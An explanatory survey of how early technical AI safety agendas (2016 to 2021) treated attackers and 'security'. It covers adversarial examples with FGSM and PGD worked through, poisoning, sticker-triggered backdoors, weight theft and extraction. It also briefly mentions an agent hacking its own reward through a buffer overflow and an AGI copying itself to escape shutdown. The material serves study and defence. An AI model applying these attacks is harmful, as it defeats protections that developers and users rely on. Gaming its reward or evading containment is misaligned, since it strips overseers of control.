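# What "security" meant in early technical AI safety agendas, 2016 to 2021

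## Background: what security protects, and what there is to protect in a machine-learning model

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing harm. Most of its technical work concerns machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities published agendas listing research problems they wanted others to take up. Some of those problems involve an attacker, and some of the agendas call them "security" problems. Computer security professionals usually use the word more broadly, to include work such as keeping thieves away from a company's files.

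*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They picked problems "ready for experimentation today", which suggests they were writing for machine-learning researchers looking for a project. Five years later, in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, Hendrycks (2021) announced a new roadmap he had written with researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he and his co-authors said they hoped it would guide the research community and help it grow. Policy readers learned about AI safety through intermediaries such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose briefs presented it as a search for technical solutions to unintended behaviour.

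### A classifier that a company offers online

Suppose a company sells online marketplaces an image classifier that filters listings. The classifier takes the photograph from a listing and returns two probabilities, one for "weapon" and one for "no weapon". If the probability of "weapon" is high, the marketplace blocks the listing.

To build the filter, the company collects many photographs and pays people to label them. The classifier is a neural network, in effect a very long formula that turns the pixels of a photograph into the two probabilities. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the answers are useless. A training program runs labelled photographs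 through the network, measures how far the answers are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this many times. The company then tests the network on other photographs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of attacks on machine learning, insist that the test photographs must play no part in training, because only unfamiliar examples measure how well a model generalises.

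After training, the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model on a new photograph is called inference. The company does this on its own servers, where it also keeps the file with the weights. The marketplaces never receive that file but have query access, which means they can send a photograph and get an answer back. Some services return only the most likely label, while others also return the probabilities, which tell an attacker more.

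The company now owns several things that somebody might want to steal, spoil or block: the labelled photographs, the training code, the network's design (its architecture), the weights file, the running service, and its engineers' knowledge of how to make such filters work. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, singled out the weights of the most advanced models because they combine the results of costly computing, data and research. A rival with the file could avoid paying for all of that again, and would need only enough computing power to run the model, plus the architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

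### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security had its vocabulary long before anyone attacked a neural network. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a United States government standard issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2004, sets out three objectives. NIST's glossary still defines *security objective* simply as "Confidentiality, integrity, or availability." Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability is lost when something disrupts access to the information or its use, according to the standard's definition as reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records.

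The filter can lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a contractor copies the weights file onto a drive and takes it home, the company has lost confidentiality, even though the filter works as before and customers have no reason to notice. If a gun seller retouches a photograph until the filter returns "no weapon", the filter has lost integrity. If a competitor floods the service with queries, the marketplaces wait for answers and availability suffers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of such attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a subtler attack on availability, in which the attacker sends inputs that increase the computing time and energy the model needs.

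The integrity case stretches the older definition. The gun seller altered nothing that belonged to the company, including its weights, code and stored photographs. Papernot and colleagues still count this as an integrity attack because they use the term for any attack that induces outputs of the attacker's choosing. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) states the expectation behind this usage, which is that people want correct predictions even on inputs nobody has vouched for. Traditional software also faces hostile inputs, but with a classifier, engineers have no written rule for what a weapon looks like that they could use to check its answer.

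Papernot and colleagues consider availability ill defined for a model in isolation, since availability is a property of the whole system around it. Vassilev and colleagues note that specialists in attacks on machine learning tend to call confidentiality "privacy", whether the leak is of training data or of a model's weights or architecture, so a "privacy attack" in this literature may not involve anybody's personal data. By the end of the period, the three aims had reached the general literature on large models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on models that serve as a common base for many applications, placed users' data under confidentiality and deceptive inputs under integrity. It compared such a model to an operating system, a single point of failure for everything that developers build on it.

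### Threat models

No company can protect everything from everyone. A threat model states what the defender wants to protect (the asset), from whom (the attacker), and what the attacker knows and can do. Papernot and colleagues, like security engineers generally, measure security against the goals and capabilities of a particular adversary, so the claim that a filter is "secure" has no definite meaning without a threat model. Here are three threat models for the same filter.

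| Attacker | Asset | Knowledge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller with a forbidden listing | Correct answers from the filter | The answers to earlier queries | Choose which photographs to send |
| A supplier of labelled photographs | Correct answers from the filter | The task and part of the training data | Add or alter training examples |
| An intruder with an employee's password | The weights file | Where the company stores it | Read and copy files on the servers |

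Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows it fully, including its weights, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complained that authors used "black box" inconsistently and asked them to specify exactly how much access they allowed and who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins. If the defender has to commit first and the attacker then adapts, defence becomes extremely difficult, which Goodfellow considered the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

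Researchers who study a white-box attacker assume that the attacker already has the model's weights, and ask how easily the attacker can then fool the model. Vassilev and colleagues defend this assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case, which is reasonable. But it means the experiment starts from a situation that would already be a disaster for the company in the example. Papernot and colleagues mention one way an attacker might get the weights, which is to reverse engineer a model that a developer has shipped to smartphones.

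### The attacks by name

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a trained model err, such as the seller's retouched photograph. Goodfellow, who coined the term, stresses that the attacker does not have to start with an ordinary picture and change it slightly. He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example, because he had looked for a context that would fool the model. A state-of-the-art vision model tagged the photograph only as "material".

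Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model makes mistakes or behaves as the attacker wants. The supplier in the table could label a few thousand pistols "no weapon" and make the filter worse at recognising pistols in general, though the company might well catch this in testing. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, which makes it harder to catch. To create one, the supplier could add a small yellow sticker to some of the pistols and mislabel only those. The filter would then perform well on ordinary test photographs but let through pistols that carry the sticker. The attacker has to tamper with the training data and later put the trigger in an input.

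A model's ability to behave correctly when an attacker chooses its inputs or part of its training data is its adversarial robustness.

Weight theft means copying the file that holds a model's weights without permission. Model extraction means reconstructing all or part of a model from its answers to queries. For example, an attacker might send the filter a million photographs and train a copy on the replies, without breaking into the company's servers. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Goodfellow calls extraction "model theft", but they require different defences. The company can slow extraction by limiting the number of queries, but that limit doesn't stop a contractor from copying the weights onto a drive.

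Lab compromise is unauthorised access to a developer's computers, staff accounts, code or training process. It can lead to any of the losses above, since an intruder who reaches the right servers may copy the weights, plant a backdoor or switch the service off. Papernot and colleagues regard anyone who can tamper with the learning algorithm as very powerful and hard to defend against. Attackers can also take a developer's technical know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while its know-how sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads. They list 44 routes by which it can leak. The experts they consulted rated human weaknesses, such as careless talk at a conference, as highly feasible routes even for the least capable adversaries.

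Specialists in attacks on machine learning knew about this last category and left it to others. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues observed that the secrecy of data and model during training depends on who can get into the system that hosts them. They called this "a traditional access control problem" and excluded it from their survey. Nine years later, Vassilev and colleagues similarly left attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to the taxonomies of ordinary cybersecurity. Their catalogue therefore includes model extraction but not breaking into a server to copy the weights.

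### Accidents and attacks

The filter can also fail without an attacker. If its training photographs showed only modern firearms, it might pass an antique duelling pistol listed by an honest seller who didn't know the rules. This would be an accident, which Amodei and colleagues define as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other implementation errors. An attack requires someone who deliberately tries to make the filter fail.

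Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) build their account of the two fields on this contrast in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. As they describe the traditional use of the terms, safety aims to prevent harm that a system does to the world around it, mostly by accident, while security aims to protect the system itself from malicious people. If the filter misses one pistol in a thousand and sellers are honest, the marketplace can expect roughly one miss per thousand pistols and decide whether that is acceptable. A dishonest seller, however, looks for a photograph that gets past the filter and then uses it every time. Qi and colleagues note that a fault that chance would trigger once in a million uses may work on every attempt for an attacker who controls the route to it. Security people therefore care more about the worst case than about average error rates.

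In practice, safety and security overlap. A successful attack on the filter puts a gun on sale, so a security failure causes the kind of harm that safety work exists to prevent. Intentions can also be unclear. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of a system that failed this way. Leveson (2020) prefers not to separate safety and security. She argues that definitions are human inventions and should be judged by whether they help solve the problem. She proposes a single definition that covers both, and wants security to include more than protecting information and keeping out intruders.

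Current official usage keeps them apart but draws the boundary elsewhere. In the glossary by Bengio and colleagues, the safety of an AI system covers harm from both malicious misuse and malfunction, and robustness includes withstanding malicious users. Security is resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. In these terms, the gun seller is most naturally a robustness problem and the intruder a security problem. But the glossary dates from 2026, so we can't use it to settle what anyone meant ten years earlier.

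Qi and colleagues think that loose usage causes problems. In their hypothetical example, academics campaign for "AI safety" rules and mean the phrase to include security, but don't say so. Policymakers, who are used to treating the two separately, then write rules that leave security out.

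## What the agendas said about attackers and security

The oldest of the agendas, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), used "security" much as a computer security professional would. The article, which *AI Magazine* had already published in 2015, grew out of a conference that year and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It set out work for economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

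"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides robustness research for computer scientists into verification, validity, control and security. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means that a system meeting its specification has no unwanted effects, and control means that people can still correct the system once it is running. Security means preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".

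Most of what follows under that heading concerns ordinary software. Russell and colleagues expected AI systems to make up a growing share of what hackers can attack, and they wanted to protect these systems by reducing bugs in code. Their main example was SAFE, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its hardware and software were meant to support memory safety, which stops a program from reading or writing memory it should not access, and fault isolation, which stops a failure in one part from spreading to the rest. They thought such systems could greatly reduce flaws like Heartbleed and the "Bash" bug, two vulnerabilities that had recently caused widespread alarm. They also wanted machine learning to help defenders detect intrusions, analyse malware and find exploitable errors in other programs.

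Russell and colleagues' definition does not quite cover theft, because a contractor who copies a weights file manipulates nothing. But their examples go further. Heartbleed was a confidentiality failure that let outsiders read the memory of web servers, including passwords and encryption keys. A developer who removed such flaws would also make a model harder to steal, though they did not draw that connection. They also left out adversarial examples and poisoning, although Christian Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013.

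For the longer term, they wrote that a very capable AI system that cannot be made to behave well may need a "container", and that security engineers would then have to plan for attacks from within the system as well as from outsiders. Containing an arbitrary system might prove too hard, so they suggested designing the system and its container together. They were unsure whether AI would make security easier or harder overall, but thought that cryptography gave defenders the advantage.

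### One question and six citations

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues set security aside on the first page of their paper. They strongly supported work on it and on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but the paper was about accidents.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated five accident problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, using examples in which nobody wants the robot to fail. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owners can't inspect everything it does (scalable oversight). While learning, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and what it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

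Distributional shift is the problem that most resembles an attack. Amodei and colleagues describe a model trained on one distribution of inputs, p₀, and then used on another, p*. They want the model to perform well on p* most of the time and to recognise when it is performing badly. An attacker who chooses the inputs in effect chooses p*. But Amodei and colleagues had in mind unplanned changes, such as when a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings has to cope with noise.

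Security techniques do appear under reward hacking, where the robot itself exploits weaknesses. Much of the agenda concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a type of memory bug, in the code that computes its reward and uses it to get a very high score. They suggest isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, as security engineers do with untrusted programs, and planting vulnerabilities as trip wires. They also warn that if a neural network computes the reward, adversarial examples may fool it.

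"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions outside attackers in one line near the end, in a list of related problems that also includes privacy, fairness, abuse, transparency and policy: "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?" (A footnote distinguishes this from abuse, in which the adversary controls the system.) Read literally, the question could include theft, since an adversary can copy a model. The six citations that follow, as many as for fairness and more than for any other item in the list, are a better guide to the intended meaning than the literal wording.

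Three of the six concern corrupted data. Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu wrote two of these, both in 2015. In one they work out which changes to a training set would best serve an attacker, and in the other they attack latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding topics in a collection of documents. The third is by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), and Jacob Steinhardt is also an author of the agenda. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* addresses how a manager can pick out good work when many of its raters are unreliable or hostile.

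In Steinhardt and colleagues' model, n workers rate n items. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, but the manager doesn't know which ones, and the rest may behave arbitrarily. The manager can check a few items personally. They proved that the manager can still select almost all of the good items, with at most a fraction ε of bad ones among them, and that nobody's workload grows with n. If β is the share of items that are good, each worker has to supply on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings and the manager on the order of 1/(βε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the share of reliable workers therefore raises the bound on each worker's ratings eightfold but doesn't change the manager's. The attack resembles poisoning, because ratings like these can become training labels, but the problem arises even when there is no trained model to attack.

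Two of the citations concern inputs. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune found in 2015 that neural networks confidently label images that are unrecognisable to people. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, which Papernot and others wrote in 2016, is about attackers who can fool a model even though they can only query it. It is the only paper that Amodei and colleagues cite for security in their introduction.

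The last of the six, a taxonomy, is the broadest and the most likely to cover theft. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learning systems. Course notes on the article, which share its title, list two security goals, integrity and availability, and divide attacks by whether the attacker can influence the training data. An open textbook from eCampusOntario explains the goals with a spam filter, where attacks on integrity produce more false negatives, letting spam through, and attacks on availability produce more false positives, blocking legitimate mail. The textbook also covers attacks that extract confidential information from a classifier, but does not credit that category to Barreno and colleagues. Going by these secondary accounts, the taxonomy covers attacks that make a model give wrong answers and omits confidentiality, the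 goal that theft violates.

The black-box paper does involve copying a model, but only to help the attacker make the original err. Goodfellow, Papernot and four co-authors explained the method in *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post published eight months after the agenda. To design an adversarial example, an attacker normally uses the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would change the probabilities. A defender can hide the gradient, for instance by returning only the most likely label. The attacker then uses model extraction to build a substitute with its own gradient, and inputs that fool the substitute very often fool the original too.

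In the same post, OpenAI called adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on", because they were concrete, tractable in the short term and still difficult. It added in brackets that it would have to explore many aspects of machine learning security before it could build safe and widely distributed AI. It did not list the other aspects, and it ended the post by inviting researchers to work on adversarial examples.

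### The adversary as part of the environment

Later in 2017, researchers at DeepMind included adversaries in a set of tests for learning agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses environments made of grids of at most ten by ten cells to illustrate eight safety problems. The agent learns from a reward, while the researchers judge it by a performance score that it never sees. They call a problem specification if the reward and the score differ, and robustness if the two are the same but something else makes the task hard. They class adversaries under robustness, together with self-modification, distributional shift and safe exploration.

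In the friend-or-foe environment, the agent starts each episode in one of three rooms. Each room has two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the white room, the reward's location is random. In the green room, a programmed friend predicts from the agent's past choices which box it will open next and puts the reward there. In the red room, a programmed foe predicts in the same way but puts the reward in the other box. Both use a running estimate of the agent's habits that gives more weight to recent choices, a version of what game theorists call fictitious play.

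The best strategy depends on the room. With the friend, the agent should choose a box and stick to it, which makes the friend's prediction easy. In the white room, it can learn which box pays better. The foe can exploit any habit, so there the agent should choose at random, opening each box half the time, so that the foe can do no better than guess.

Leike and colleagues trained two recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in each room separately. They ran each for a million steps with 20 different random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. A2C learns a probability for every action, so it can learn to behave randomly. Rainbow estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the best one, except for a share of random moves that let it explore. That share fell from 100 percent to 1 percent over 900,000 steps.

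With the friend, both algorithms found the best behaviour on most runs. Rainbow also did well in the white room on most runs, but in the foe's room it learned an odd trick. It kept moving up into the wall until a random exploratory move happened to take it left or right. This made its choice of box unpredictable, and for a while the trick worked reasonably well. It stopped working as exploration faded. In the end only one move in a hundred was random, and half of those went up or down, so most episodes would reach their limit of 100 steps before a single sideways move. A2C learned to choose at random and came close to the best possible result in all three rooms. (The researchers measured this against the best fixed strategy, since neither agent had any memory of earlier choices.)

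A2C's success is weak evidence that it could withstand the kind of attackers security people worry about. The foe knows only the agent's past choices and can only move a reward. It can't disguise a box, alter the agent's code or read its weights. It is more like an opponent at rock-paper-scissors than like the gun seller or the intruder. Leike and colleagues pointed to adversarial examples, including attacks on reinforcement learning agents, as a related line of research. But they never used the word "security" in their main text, so they can't have narrowed its meaning. They also named several safety problems they had omitted because these were hard to express as gridworlds, such as interpretability and formal verification, but they didn't mention theft among them.

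"AI Safety Gridworlds" suggested that specification problems should probably have priority over robustness problems. An agent that becomes more robust earns more reward, so training already encourages robustness, whereas a faulty reward gives the agent no reason to correct it. This argument is reasonable for the foe in the red room, but it wouldn't work for theft of the agent's weights. The agent earns the same reward whether or not somebody has copied them, so training doesn't encourage it to prevent copying.

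In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's safety research blog with a post that divided technical AI safety into three areas, none with "security" in its name: specification, robustness and assurance. They thought these areas were broad enough to be useful for sorting current and future research, but they expected their views to change.

### What happened to "the secret model"

*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017), by Ion Stoica and colleagues at UC Berkeley, did include theft, or something very close to it, under security. The paper discusses mission-critical applications, personalised learning, and organisations that learn together, all settings where somebody often has data or a model to keep secret. Its section on "Secure AI" lists a category of attack in which the attacker learns the confidential training data or "the secret model".

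Stoica and colleagues proposed research on secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the rest of the machine. AI applications depend on many other systems for storage, logging and data processing, and all of that software is hard to trust. They therefore suggested splitting an AI system, running as little code as possible inside the enclave and the rest outside. They discussed adversarial learning separately, covering evasion (fooling a model with inputs) and poisoning. They considered poisoning a particular danger for systems that retrain regularly on data from untrustworthy sources.

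An enclave protects against someone who has broken into the machine or who runs it, so it would not stop model extraction. The research goal for enclaves in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* mentions data confidentiality, user privacy and the integrity of decisions, but does not refer to the model again. The agenda does at least cover attacks on a model's answers and attacks on its secrecy in the same section.

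AI safety researchers knew this agenda. Leike and colleagues cited it for the short-term challenges of deploying current systems, which they saw as complementary to their own long-term ones. The next year, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) included it in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They counted it among the recent research agendas and remarked that its connection to AGI "has all but vanished". Everitt had also worked on the gridworlds.

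Their survey includes a map of the problems in nine agendas or bodies of research, and attackers appear in only three of the entries. The Future of Life Institute's entry, based on the article by Russell and colleagues, lists "security", DeepMind's lists "adversaries", and Berkeley's lists "secure enclaves" and "adversarial learning". The entry for Amodei and colleagues lists their accident problems but omits the question about malicious adversaries, which is reasonable because they gave it little space.

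Everitt and colleagues then group the problems into clusters, one of which is security. They define it broadly, as the problem of designing AGIs "that are robust to adversaries and adversarial environments". They include agents that withstand adversarial inputs and, from the Berkeley agenda, "sandboxed AGI protected from adversaries". They present the enclave as a way to keep attackers away from an AGI, without mentioning the secret model or anything else attackers might steal.

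In the survey's section on solutions, the subsection on security covers only adversarial examples. Everitt and colleagues considered these relevant because deep learning was a likely building block of AGI. They report what they call a breakthrough by Guy Katz and colleagues, who extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear optimisation, so that it could prove facts about how certain neural networks behave. The method worked for networks with 300 units in eight layers, which were tiny compared with the image classifiers of the time. Everitt and colleagues hoped the survey would help newcomers enter the field, but a newcomer reading this subsection would have learned about no other security topic. Part of the explanation may be that they were collecting design ideas for safe AGI, which would hardly include securing a server.

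Elsewhere in the survey, Everitt and colleagues worry about copying by the AGI itself, which could run its source code on other machines so that shutting down the original would no longer stop it. They also describe a proposal to confine an AGI with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. The AGI's predictions and actions come out encrypted, and a human with the key decides when to decrypt them. Encrypted weights would also be of little use to a thief without the key, but Everitt and colleagues discuss the method only as a way to confine an AGI.

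### Robustness, monitoring and secure computers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented a revised and expanded collection of problems five years after the list of accident problems. Two of its four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had co-written the 2016 list with Amodei and colleagues. The paper named the work of Russell and colleagues as an early forerunner and divided its agenda into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Attackers play a larger part in it than in the 2016 list and appear in several places.

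Under robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss adversaries who manipulate a model's inputs, including attackers who try to get past systems that detect malware or network intruders. They complain that researchers mostly study changes to an image that stay below a small numerical limit. Malware only has to get past the detector, so it does not need to look almost identical to a harmless program, and someone trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want research on attacks that people can notice and on attacks that the defender has not seen before.

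They also suggest that defence may be practical if a developer only lets people query a model and never releases its weights, because attackers then have to work with few queries or none. This depends on the weights staying secret, since anyone who steals them can query a private copy as often as they like.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss backdoors under monitoring, as a kind of hidden functionality. Their example is a face recognition system that controls access to a building and lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant such a backdoor by uploading a few poisoned images, sentences or pieces of code to sites such as Flickr, Twitter or GitHub, where developers collect training data. Because many models now derive from a single upstream model, one compromised model could spread the backdoor widely. An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into the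 weights, which requires access to the file and so implies an intruder, an insider or a dishonest supplier. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for methods that deal with these hand-made backdoors as well. They propose methods for inspecting or cleaning models and data, not for keeping the attacker away from the weights.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* comes closest to discussing theft in its section on systemic safety, which concerns the surroundings in which people use AI. Machine learning systems run alongside ordinary software, so someone who exploits a flaw in that software might take control of an autonomous system. The paper adds that some ML systems "may also be private or unsuitable for proliferation" and will therefore need secure computers. "Proliferation" is an arms control term for the spread of weapons to more countries or groups. The secure computers are presumably meant to stop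 people from taking the model, though the paper never uses the word "theft".

The heading above this passage, however, is "ML for Cybersecurity", and all the research directions below it apply machine learning to defending computers. Hendrycks and colleagues want models that detect intruders and impersonators, find vulnerabilities in code, recognise malicious programs, predict the next phase of a cyberattack and eventually write security patches. They chose these projects because they expected most readers to be technical machine-learning researchers. The advice has some bearing on theft, since a good intrusion detector would protect a weights file along with everything else on the network. But a developer could also protect the file without machine learning, by letting fewer people read it or keeping it on a few isolated machines.

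### The documents compared

Some of these documents narrowed the meaning of "security". Everitt and colleagues did so most clearly, starting with a broad definition and ending with only adversarial examples. Amodei and colleagues asked a broad question, then cited work on corrupted data and misleading inputs. Leike and colleagues did not use the word, and Hendrycks and colleagues mostly kept it for conventional computers and put attacks on models under robustness and monitoring. Neither of these last two groups can have redefined security as adversarial robustness. They left out theft, apart from the one sentence about proliferation.

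| Document | Where attackers appear | Is the word "security" used? | Is theft of a model mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Under one of four kinds of robustness | Yes, for software flaws, cyberattacks and containment | No |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | In one question in a closing list | Yes, for what an adversary can do to a machine-learning system | No |
| OpenAI, February 2017 | Throughout | Yes, with adversarial examples as one aspect of it | Only extraction through queries, as a step towards fooling the model |
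| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | In one of eight problems, as part of the environment | No | No |
| *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, 2017 | In a section called "Secure AI" | Yes, for enclaves, evasion and poisoning | Yes, as learning "the secret model" |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | In a cluster of problems and a subsection on solutions | Yes, but the solutions cover only adversarial examples | No |
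| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Under robustness, monitoring and systemic safety | Yes, mainly for conventional computers | Implied in one sentence about proliferation |

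## Adversarial examples and poisoning, defined exactly

Researchers usually write the attacks in these agendas as optimisation problems, in which an attacker looks for the numbers that make a model's error as large as possible. Training is also an optimisation problem, because the company with the weapon filter looks for weights that make the error small. A gun seller who attacks the finished filter looks for a photograph that produces a large error. A dishonest supplier looks for training data that will lead to large errors after the filter is trained on it, and so has to work out which weights the company will end up with.

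### The worst small change to a photograph

A photograph x is a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, and θ is the filter's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the filter's answer is from the label. During training, the company keeps the photographs fixed and changes θ to lower the loss. The seller, who can't change θ, changes x to raise the loss.

To do this, the seller adds a list of changes δ, with one number for each pixel. Buyers still have to recognise the pistol, so no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. The worst change within this limit is the solution to:

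maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The altered photograph x + δ is the adversarial example. Many papers also use the term for a photograph altered by any other δ within the limit that makes the model err. With only two labels, as in the filter, a developer can check just the worst δ, because if that one fails to flip the label, no other permitted change will. The formula covers only small changes to an existing picture, so it does not cover Goodfellow's apple in a mesh bag.

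*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why a classifier ought to ignore small changes. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to distinguish two photographs whose pixel values all differ by less than that. Researchers often allow somewhat larger changes in experiments, commonly up to 8/255 (about 0.031) for small colour photographs, which people still have trouble seeing.

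### The fast gradient sign method

The loss of a neural network is a complicated function of the pixels, so attackers generally can't find the exact maximum. But over a small enough distance, a straight line is a good approximation to a smooth curve. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i, meaning how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇ₓL. For small changes:

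L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel has its own limit, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is +ε for a positive slope and −ε for a negative one. This gives:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and his co-authors named this the fast gradient sign method. It raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. It is fast because it needs only one gradient, which the network's training software can already compute. Earlier attacks required a slow search for every picture.

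For a linear classifier, the method is exact. Suppose the filter multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "weapon" if this score is positive. The slopes are then the same everywhere. To hide a pistol, the seller darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. (This assumes that no pixel is already so dark or bright that it can't change by that much.)

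Suppose a photograph has 1,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, the score is +2, and ε is 0.03. Changing one pixel by ε can lower the score by 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, so changing all 1,000 can lower it by 3, to −1, which flips the label. If the filter turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, the probability of "weapon" drops from 88 percent to 27 percent. With only 10 pixels and the same weights, the score falls by 0.03, to 1.97, and the filter still blocks the listing.

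In general, the shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The limit on each pixel, ε, stays the same as pictures get larger, but the shift grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough dimensions.

Random noise of the same size does much less damage. If each of the 1,000 pixels went up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.1. Flipping the label would take a shift more than twenty times as large, so tests on noisy photographs would almost never reveal the weakness.

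Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. Both tests used ε = 0.25. The digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily after a change of this size.

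They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way. Many common networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, so if this explanation were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they usually lay on different pieces, and that the network bent more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear argument shows that a classifier with many inputs can be vulnerable, but it is doubtful as an explanation of why deep networks are. The attack works on them anyway because it only needs the slope at x to point in a harmful direction.

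### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a version of their digit classifier, and its error rate on fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 percent for two kinds of noise. However, the classifier faced the same one-step attack in testing as in training, so these results are weak evidence of how it would cope with a better attack.

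Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole contest as a single formula:

minimise over θ the average, over pairs (x, y), of [the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from above. The developer then looks for weights that keep the average of these worst cases low. In practice, the developer takes a batch of pictures, attacks each one using the current weights, adjusts the weights to do better on the altered pictures, and repeats with the next batch.

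For the attack, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one large step. The gradient changes as the image changes, so recalculating it at each step lets the attacker follow the loss function more closely. After each step, the method resets any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the nearest value within that limit.

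If the maximum loss were small for every picture, no permitted attack could succeed. But projected gradient descent finds a high point of the loss, which may not be the highest. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The high points it reached were far apart but had almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. The experiment is good evidence for this conjecture but doesn't prove it.

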